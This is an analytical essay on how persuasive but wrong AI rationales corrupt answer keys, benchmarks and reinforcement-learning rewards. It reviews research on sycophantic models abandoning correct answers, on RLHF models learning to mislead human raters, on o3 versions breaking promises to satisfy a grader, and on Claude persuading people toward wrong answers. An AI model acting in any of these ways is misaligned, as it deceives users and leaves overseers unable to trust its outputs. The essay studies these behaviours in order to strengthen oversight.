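Suppose that models A and B are both 85% accurate on the 1,000 questions. The key is wrong on 60 of them. Each model answers 40 of those 60 correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on the other 20, but the two models don't get the same 40 right. B is right on 27 of the 40 that A gets right and on 13 of the 20 that A gets wrong. Both models score 83% against the original key.

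| Disagreements that the maintainers resolve | Errors left in the key | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 83% | 83% |
| A's only | 20 | 87% | 84.4% |
| A's and B's | 7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |

When the maintainers resolve only A's disagreements, they correct 40 labels. B gains credit for 27 answers and loses it for the 13 where it had made the same mistake as the key, so it finishes 2.6 percentage points behind A, although the two models are equally accurate. GPT-4o and DeBERTa were in B's position when Nahum and colleagues re-scored them, because only GPT-4's and PaLM 2's answers had determined which labels the experts checked.

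When the maintainers also resolve B's disagreements, they find another 13 errors. The seven errors that remain are on questions where both models gave the key's wrong answer. Each model gets the same seven undeserved points, so both scores are slightly too high, but the difference between them is exact. Vendrow and colleagues used a similar method when they inspected the disagreements of several models.

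The comparison is exact only for the models whose disagreements the maintainers have resolved. If a third model answers those seven questions correctly, it will lose seven points because the key is wrong, and its developer will have good reason to dispute the key again.

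## How often do persuasive but wrong explanations win?

The examples so far used invented rates of 60% and 20% for how often an adjudicator accepts a wrong rationale. Measured rates vary even more. In one set of tests, model judges dropped a correct answer between 16% and 76% of the time on average, depending on the form of the objection. In another, people who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT gave the wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who answered the same questions without help.

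### Models that judge objections to their own answers

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how eight language models respond to objections. The models, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three versions of Llama, answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. The researchers then found questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's reasoning as an objection to the other's answer. Nobody had asked the objecting model to mislead, so its errors were ordinary mistakes, as they usually are in a dispute over an answer key.

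The original answer was right in about half of the pairs. When it was wrong, the objection always supported the right answer. Each judge therefore has a wrongful overturn rate, which is how often it abandons a right answer, and a rightful overturn rate, which is how often it abandons a wrong one. A judge that accepted every objection would score 100% on both.

The table shows averages over the eight models. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a change of mind, which is the second rate divided by the first.

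| Form of the objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 |
| Formal follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 1.5 |
| Formal follow-up with half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 1.5 |
| Formal follow-up with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 1.9 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 1.5 |
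| Casual remark on one point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% | 1.5 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 1.2 |

The models abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones in every case, so the objections improved their accuracy on this balanced set. Disputes over a good answer key are usually not balanced. In the earlier example, the label was right in 950 of 1,400 disputes and wrong in 450. A judge that changed its mind at the rates found for full reasoning would correct 299 of the wrong labels but overturn 429 of the right ones. If it judged the arguments side by side, it would correct 250 and overturn 295. These estimates are rough because the models in the experiment were reconsidering their own answers, not an answer key.

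#### Follow-up objections and side-by-side judging

Seven of the eight models abandoned correct answers more often when an objection came as a follow-up than when they judged the same argument alongside the original. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its correct answers after a follow-up, but 43.4% when it judged the two arguments together. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 26.8% after a follow-up and 35.7% when it judged the arguments together.

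Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Side-by-side judging also made the models keep more of their wrong answers, but even more of their right ones, so it improved accuracy more than any other form tested.

#### The effect of reasoning

Adding reasoning made objections more persuasive whether or not they were correct. When formal objections included the full reasoning rather than the answer alone, the share of right answers that the models abandoned rose from 16.4% to 45.2%, and the share of wrong answers they abandoned rose from 31.7% to 66.4%. On the balanced set, the extra corrections outnumbered the extra mistakes. But the likelihood ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.5, so a model's change of mind was weaker evidence that its original answer was wrong when the objection included the full reasoning.

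#### The effect of a casual tone

The bare, casual assertion "The answer should be C" persuaded the models more often than a full argument did. It also worked far better than the formal objection that gave only the answer, although both contained the same information. Tone may not fully explain this difference, because the formal version also included an instruction to weigh the objection against the model's earlier analysis. The other two casual forms contained much less reasoning than a full formal argument, or none, but were only slightly less persuasive.

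#### Better objections did succeed more often

Whether the models gave way was related to the quality of the arguments. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the original argument and the objection out of 25 in 319 of the disputes with full reasoning. On average, the objection scored 0.9 points higher in the 187 disputes where the model gave way, and the original argument scored 2.6 points higher in the 132 where it held firm.

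That difference of about 3.5 points is statistically significant, but the gap between the two arguments typically varied by six or seven points from one dispute to the next. Many weak objections therefore won and many strong ones lost. The scorer was also a language model, so it may have favored the same kinds of argument as the judges.

### Do newer models hold firm?

Some newer models resist wrong objections much better than others. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and mathematical diagrams. On questions that a model had answered correctly, a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer. When the user did this after the model had replied, Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer 10.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 23.6%. The rates were 44.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, 51.2% for Claude Sonnet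 4.6 and 54.5% for Mistral Small 4.

Simply stating the wrong answer was again the most effective form of pressure. On average, it worked better than claiming expertise or saying that other people agreed.

The rates were highest on the pathology questions. In 95.7% of those conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning included concessions to the user. But these were yes/no questions, so guessing would get about half right, and the five models had initially answered only 53% to 66% correctly. Many of the correct answers they abandoned were probably guesses.

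Islam and colleagues tested only right answers, so their results don't show whether the models would have given up wrong answers more readily. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 trials with eleven leading models and found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish the two, which is why it matters to measure separately how often models give up right and wrong answers. The ranking of the models also depended heavily on whether the user asserted the opposite answer or only questioned the original one.

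Models also give in when the disputed work is someone else's. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student submits a correct solution to a problem about forces on a structure but insists that it is wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed the correct solution only 56.5% of the time, less often than any proprietary model in the test. Part of this shortfall comes from problems the model could not solve.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy in longer conversations. With an ordinary prompt, they failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the tests. An instruction to prioritize accuracy lowered the rate for every model, but seven of the eight then failed more often to give users validation that they deserved. An adjudicator with similar instructions might likewise reject more bad objections but also more good ones.

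### People who read a wrong explanation

Persuasive explanations can also sway human adjudicators, though perhaps less than they sway models. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written rationales changed people's judgments of how plausible everyday statements were, and changed other models' judgments more.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how often people follow wrong explanations when checking facts. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true, with 20 claims per person. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. Another group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

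ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, using the same Wikipedia paragraphs that some people were given to read. Its explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the paragraphs did (73%), and people took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, accuracy was only 35%, compared with 49% for people who had no help and 54% for those who read the paragraphs.

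Readers who resisted a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled it false, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his place of burial as the Bronx. A reader needs no outside knowledge to notice that mistake. An explanation that is consistent but contains an invented fact is harder to catch. ChatGPT supported a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers by repeating that he did, when he ranked fifth.

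When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs were still right only 43% of the time. That was less often than people who saw the paragraphs alone, though the two groups spent equally long on each claim. With 16 people in each group, differences of this size are uncertain.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar effect when people had no way to verify an answer. Both the model's reasoning and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

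#### When explanations helped people catch mistakes

Explanations can help people tell an AI's correct answers from its mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who also saw an explanation agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its mistakes.

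This is likely because an LSAT question contains almost everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. Readers of ChatGPT's explanations, by contrast, would have needed to know how many games Joe Torre had won compared with other managers. Even on the LSAT, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

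In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether people make better use of a model's research when they don't see its conclusion. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

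The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Raters without help were right 67.3% of the time, and those who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict lowered accuracy to 69.8%, which was not significantly better than no help.

These averages combine two opposite effects. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the assistant was right, but lowered it from 61.5% to about 45% (calculated from the published averages) when the assistant was wrong. The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

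The first two columns of figures below compare these results with those for the Wikipedia claims. The last column estimates accuracy if the AI were right only 32% of the time, as in the earlier example of disputes with an answer key.

| Task | What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Estimate if the AI is right 32% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | The claim only | 61% | 49% | 53% |
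| Wikipedia claims | ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 52% |
| Wikipedia claims | Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 62% |
| Wikipedia claims | Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini's sentences | The sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% | 65% |
| Gemini's sentences | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 69% |
| Gemini's sentences | Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 58% |

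An explanation that helps people across a set of questions may therefore not help them, or may even mislead them, in disputes with a good answer key. ChatGPT's explanations helped as much as the Wikipedia paragraphs because ChatGPT was right about most of the claims. By these averages, the paragraphs help more when the model is right less than about 70% of the time. The estimates assume that people would react to each explanation the same way no matter how often the model was wrong.

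The DeepMind experiment also depended on an answer key. The researchers counted the assistant as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of three trained fact-checkers. If some of those labels were wrong, a few of the raters who seemed to have been misled by the assistant were actually right. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they didn't report an error rate.

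#### Warnings, bonuses and practice

Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the assistant could be wrong, but many still followed its mistakes. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't significantly improve the raters' overall results.

Practice mattered more. In a later round with many of the same people, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with the assistant's confidence score made raters less accurate than they were without help. The specialists who review benchmarks may be more like these practiced raters than like beginners, so there is a stronger case for hiding the verdict from them than for expecting quotations to help.

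### When the persuader is trying to mislead

A model that disputes an answer key is usually just mistaken, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model argues for an answer it has been told is wrong. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was told to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

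| Persuader | Quiz accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Quiz accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Compared with that score, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by about eight points. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek V3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers.

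The quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success rate when arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. People followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, down from 72.6% before.

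An adjudicator who reads many rationales from one model might learn the same caution, but only if they recognize some of its errors. The quiz also banned web searches, whereas an adjudicator can usually look things up.

### What persuasion on opinions can show about facts

Current models can persuade people better than expert human debaters, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions an average of 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

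The AI systems lost their advantage when the researchers held them to human speed and message length. Under these limits, they made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups in the experiment, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had made things up.

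Liu and colleagues suggest instead that Claude succeeded in the quiz because it used more words of total certainty, such as "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than people did. The number of claims may matter more in a long conversation about policy than in a short exchange about a trivia question.

We can't use these shifts in opinion to estimate how often an adjudicator would wrongly overturn a verdict. A policy question has no reference label, so someone who changes their mind about it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The participants were also giving their own views, whereas an adjudicator has to check the argument. The quiz is closer to a dispute over an answer key because its questions had right answers.

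The findings about factual claims apply more directly here, since a rationale for changing an answer key also consists largely of factual claims. A longer rationale gives the adjudicator more to check, and false claims they don't check may still influence them.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not protect an answer key, because maintainers who accept a wrong rationale change the label while they still find it convincing, and the label stays changed after the persuasion wears off.

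## What happens when disputed verdicts are used to train the model?

A wrong verdict used in training changes the model, whereas one on a benchmark only distorts a score. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more likely and others less likely, so if the grader rewards a wrong answer, the model becomes more likely to give that answer again.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. With a common algorithm called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training compares the answers with one another. The *advantage* of an answer determines how strongly training pushes the model towards it or away from it:

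advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and the answer key is wrong. Twelve answers are right, two match the key, and two are wrong in other ways. The two that match the key have an advantage of about +2.6, and the other 14 have about −0.4. Training therefore pushes the model away from the right answer, although it gave that answer most of the time.

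In RLHF, a reward model learns from raters' judgments and then scores the outputs of the model in training. A single mistaken rating has little effect, because the reward model learns from thousands of ratings. A mistake that many raters make does more harm, because the reward model learns it and applies it to outputs that nobody has rated.

Raters share mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), experienced student programmers judged whether model-written programs were correct. Their judgments correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests. Averaging more raters' judgments would cancel out individual mistakes but not shared ones, so by a standard formula, even a very large panel's average would correlate with the tests at only about 0.62 (0.49/√0.63).

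### How many wrong verdicts can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate many random errors, but it copes less well with errors that recur every time the model meets the same question.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training a small model, Qwen3 8B, on short Python problems. For each attempt at a problem, there was a fixed chance that the researchers would swap passes and failures in all the test results. With a chance of up to 20%, the trained model scored within one percentage point of a model trained without errors. At 30% it was about two points behind, and at 40% it did much worse. These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the effect at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

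Reversing the results for a whole group of answers reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times its correct value. At *p* = 0.2, training still pushes in the right direction with 60% of its original strength, and at *p* = 0.5 the average advantage is zero. This assumes the errors are random, so a problem that gets a wrong verdict on one attempt will probably get a correct one on the next. The assumption fails when the answer key is wrong, because the problem then gets the same wrong verdict every time.

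A model judge's mistakes are not random either. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, though they ran each judge only once.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems in which some or all of the recorded answers were mistakes the same model had made earlier. When every recorded answer was wrong, the model's accuracy on a standard test was 9% lower than after training on correct answers, and about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When 10% were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower on average.

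The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from correct ones because its answers already tended to match the wrong labels. A rising reward can therefore mean that the labels now match more of the model's mistakes.

An earlier study found that training on entirely wrong labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked its data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the matching code missed an equivalent answer. These grading errors made wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

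*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. The researchers also replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and found that performance usually stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the labels wrong. The two findings are compatible if a loss of a few percent counts as "close". Models that learned their training answers fastest were generally less robust, and Llama learned wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems almost as quickly as correct ones.

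Real datasets can have far more than 30% wrong labels. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, which pairs questions in English with database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Correcting BIRD was clearly worthwhile, but careless corrections to a dataset with fewer errors could do more harm than the original errors. In the earlier example of a model with 90% accuracy, accepting its answer in every disagreement would raise the number of wrong labels from 50 to 100 per 1,000. All 100 wrong labels would match the model's answers, so the model would earn full reward for repeating its mistakes.

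### The case for letting models correct labels

Models can find mistakes that raters miss, as OpenAI's critic models did in ChatGPT's training data in 2024. These critics look for false passes, so a successful objection lowers the reward. But a model that disputes its own failures gains reward when it succeeds, which gives it an incentive to argue for a pass.

Nahum and colleagues tested whether automatic corrections improve training. They used the combined answers of their language models to flag doubtful labels in the training data from their four datasets, then either removed the flagged examples or switched their labels, and trained two small classifiers on the results. Performance improved by up to 4%, but only when they acted on disagreements where the language models were highly confident. Removing or relabeling the same number of examples at random did not help.

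At a confidence threshold of 95%, the researchers changed the labels on about 9% of the examples. If two-thirds of those labels were wrong, as in the test sample, switching them would correct 6% of the training set's labels and make another 3% wrong, reducing the share of wrong labels from about 13% to 10%. Removing the examples would reduce it further, to about 8%, yet switching worked better. The researchers suggest this is because switching keeps all the data.

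The test may also have favored switching, because any mistakes the language models shared with the unchecked test labels counted as correct. A classifier that learned to answer like the language models would get credit for some of those mistakes.

The classifiers that Zuo and colleagues trained also did better when models rather than annotators identified the errors to remove. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which measure how well they predicted crowd workers' labels.

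| Training labels | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All the annotators' original labels | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Without the errors the annotators found | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Without the errors the models found | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.63 to 0.68 |

This is weaker evidence for model corrections than it appears. BERT scored best after Qwen 7B filtered the labels with access to all the rival explanations, but in that setting Qwen 7B ranked the annotators' errors no better than chance. Filtering can therefore raise F1 without finding the real errors, perhaps because it leaves fewer labels per sentence pair. Nahum's group had included a comparison with random removal, but Zuo and colleagues did not.

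### When a model has learned a wrong label

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes how a wrong label affected one model during training. The problem asked for the area of a triangle, which was 24 cm², but the label was 48, so the model had earned more reward for answering 48. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48, at one point adding "I keep writing 48 by accident." It gave 48 as its final answer, even though its last line of algebra gave 24.

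Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with wrong labels. Researchers traced the answer 48 to an internal feature that was active while the model read the problem, before it had calculated anything. This suggests that the model had memorized the rewarded answer during training, though it could still do the calculation.

Comparing the model's final answer with this label would not have revealed the error, because the two matched. The evidence was in the model's reasoning, which anyone could check: if −½*S* = −12, then *S* = 24. Developers could search training records for reasoning that contradicts the final answer and recheck the labels of those problems. They couldn't assume those labels were wrong, because Anthropic doesn't report how often thrashing also occurred when the label was right.

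Developers who want to find wrong labels by comparing them with the model's answers should do so before training on those labels, because the model may learn to reproduce the errors.

### When a persuasive objection earns reward

Suppose a model can object whenever the grader fails one of its answers, and it earns the reward if the objection succeeds. It answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The grader passes those 70 and fails the other 30, but the model's objections succeed on 6 of those 30 (20%), so it earns the reward on 76 questions.

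| | Right answers | Wrong answers rescued | Total rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70 | 6 of 30 (20%) | 76 |
| More persuasive | 70 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 85 |
| More accurate | 81.25 | 3.75 of 18.75 (20%) | 85 |

If the model becomes persuasive enough to overturn the verdicts on 50% of its wrong answers, it earns a reward on 85 questions without getting any more of them right. It would need about 11 more right answers per 100 to gain as much through accuracy. Someone watching only the reward could not tell whether the model had become more persuasive or more accurate.

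If *a* is the share of answers that are right and *r* is the share of wrong answers that the model gets accepted by objecting, the average reward is *a* + *r*(1 − *a*). A right answer earns only 1 − *r* more than a wrong one on average, because some wrong answers are rewarded too. This difference is 0.8 when *r* is 20% and 0.5 when *r* is 50%, so the model gains less from being right as it becomes more persuasive.

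The incentive is strongest on questions that the model can't answer. If all 16 of its attempts are wrong and the grader fails them all, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If objections overturn three of those verdicts, those three attempts have an advantage of about +2.1 and the other 13 about −0.5. Training can then reinforce only whatever made the three objections succeed.

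Objections also correct real mistakes by the grader. Suppose the grader had wrongly failed ten of the 70 right answers, and objections overturned eight of those verdicts along with the verdicts on six of the 30 wrong answers. Eight of the 14 overturns would be correct, but the model would learn just as much from the other six.

### Did human feedback teach models to mislead raters?

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

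People then judged the models' outputs from before and after this training. They had three minutes for each answer about a story, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
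| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Both story models invented evidence, but people found it more convincing after training, and the arguments were self-contradictory less often. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the short tests that raters wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

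Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the story experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story, so they couldn't determine which answer was right. The model in training received only a shortened story, which lacked enough information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases.

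Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the programming experiment, where they found that the training setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

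The critique makes the study poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the model enough information to answer. But people did accept more of the wrong answers after training, and the study's faults help explain why. Like the model with 16 wrong attempts, the story model could rarely work out the right answer, so it could earn more reward only by arguing better. An adjudicator who rewards explanations without checking them against the source would create a similar incentive.

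### Models that follow the grader's preferences

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained each version further on invented documents about what different people and systems prefer. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed.

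The researchers then gave the models a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. A model could keep its promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
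| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what the documents had taught it about the grader. In one example, its reasoning included the question "Would grader mark that as a pass?" before it made and broke the promise. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, later versions followed the grader's more often on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

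None of these tests involved a disputed answer, and the versions of o3 came from a training run, not a public release. Still, a model that adapts its code to the grader might also adapt its explanations to the adjudicator. If every successful objection earns reward, such a model has an incentive to object even when its own reasoning shows that the verdict is right.

### Preference labels that no fact can settle

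Many training labels record which of two replies a rater preferred, and often neither choice is factually correct or incorrect. In the two public preference datasets mentioned earlier, annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Most of the rest is label variation, meaning that raters legitimately differ, and "correcting" those labels would erase the differences from the training data.

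A rationale for changing a preference label can appeal only to the raters' written guidelines. If the guidelines require a reply in the user's language and the preferred reply is in another, the label is wrong and anyone can confirm it. But if the guidelines require replies to be both brief and thorough, a model can defend the shorter reply with the first rule and the longer one with the second. Unless the guidelines give one rule priority, both labels are defensible, and a better argument for one label shows only that the model argued for it well, not that the label is correct.

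Changing such a label also exaggerates how much better one reply is. Many reward models give each reply a score *s* and estimate the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B)))

If seven of ten raters prefer reply A, the difference in scores that fits their choices is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If a persuasive rationale leads two more raters to choose A, the difference rises to ln 9, or about 2.2. Training then pushes the model much harder towards A, even though neither reply has changed.

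### When raters see the model's opinion first

If raters see a model's suggestion, it can influence their labels before any dispute begins. In the Google DeepMind experiment on checking Gemini's sentences, the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong.

Developers often combine several raters by majority vote, which makes a shared suggestion more harmful. The table shows the estimated effect of a vote among three raters, based on the accuracy of a single rater in that experiment, where the assistant was right 60.5% of the time. The estimate assumes that raters who have seen the same material differ only by chance.

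| | One rater | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, assistant right | 71% | 80% |
| Working alone, assistant wrong | 62% | 67% |
| Working alone, all sentences | 67% | 75% |
| Seeing the assistant's verdict, assistant right | 86% | 95% |
| Seeing the assistant's verdict, assistant wrong | 45% | 43% |
| Seeing the assistant's verdict, all sentences | 70% | 74% |

The assistant's suggestion makes a single rater slightly more accurate but does not improve the accuracy of the majority vote. When the assistant is wrong, more than half of the raters follow it, so adding raters makes the wrong label more likely. The raters would also agree more often, which a developer could mistake for a sign of better labels.

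Raters may see such suggestions even if the developer doesn't provide them. Nahum and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers increasingly use language models in their work. If a worker consults the model whose answers are in dispute, or one that makes similar mistakes, the worker's label is no longer an independent check.

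## Does hearing both sides in a debate protect the judge?

Hearing both sides usually protects a judge better than hearing only one. The benefit is clearest when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge hasn't read. When the judge has the same information as the debaters, model judges often do little better after a debate than when they answer alone.

### The debate game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, training rewards each of the two AI agents only for convincing the human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, an agent does best by telling the truth.

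One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents pick out the one line of argument that decides the matter, so the judge doesn't need to compare everything about the two places.

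In principle, a weak judge could settle very hard questions this way. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and how many of them lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

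The judge also needs evidence the debaters can't fake. As Irving and colleagues point out, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

In a debate over an answer key, one model would defend the reference label, another the disputed answer, and the adjudicator would choose between them. In practice, the adjudicator usually hears only from the model whose answer was marked wrong, as in consultancy. Most experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, but a model that disputes a label has chosen its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls this *open consultancy*.

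### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters read the passage, while the judge saw only their arguments and the excerpts they quoted. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue each side in one or two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

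In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The software marked genuine quotations from the story. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

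When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was so unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer that judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, compared with only 74% of those where it argued for the right answer. An opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that the consultant is wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success at misleading quiz takers suggests that later models are better at misleading people.

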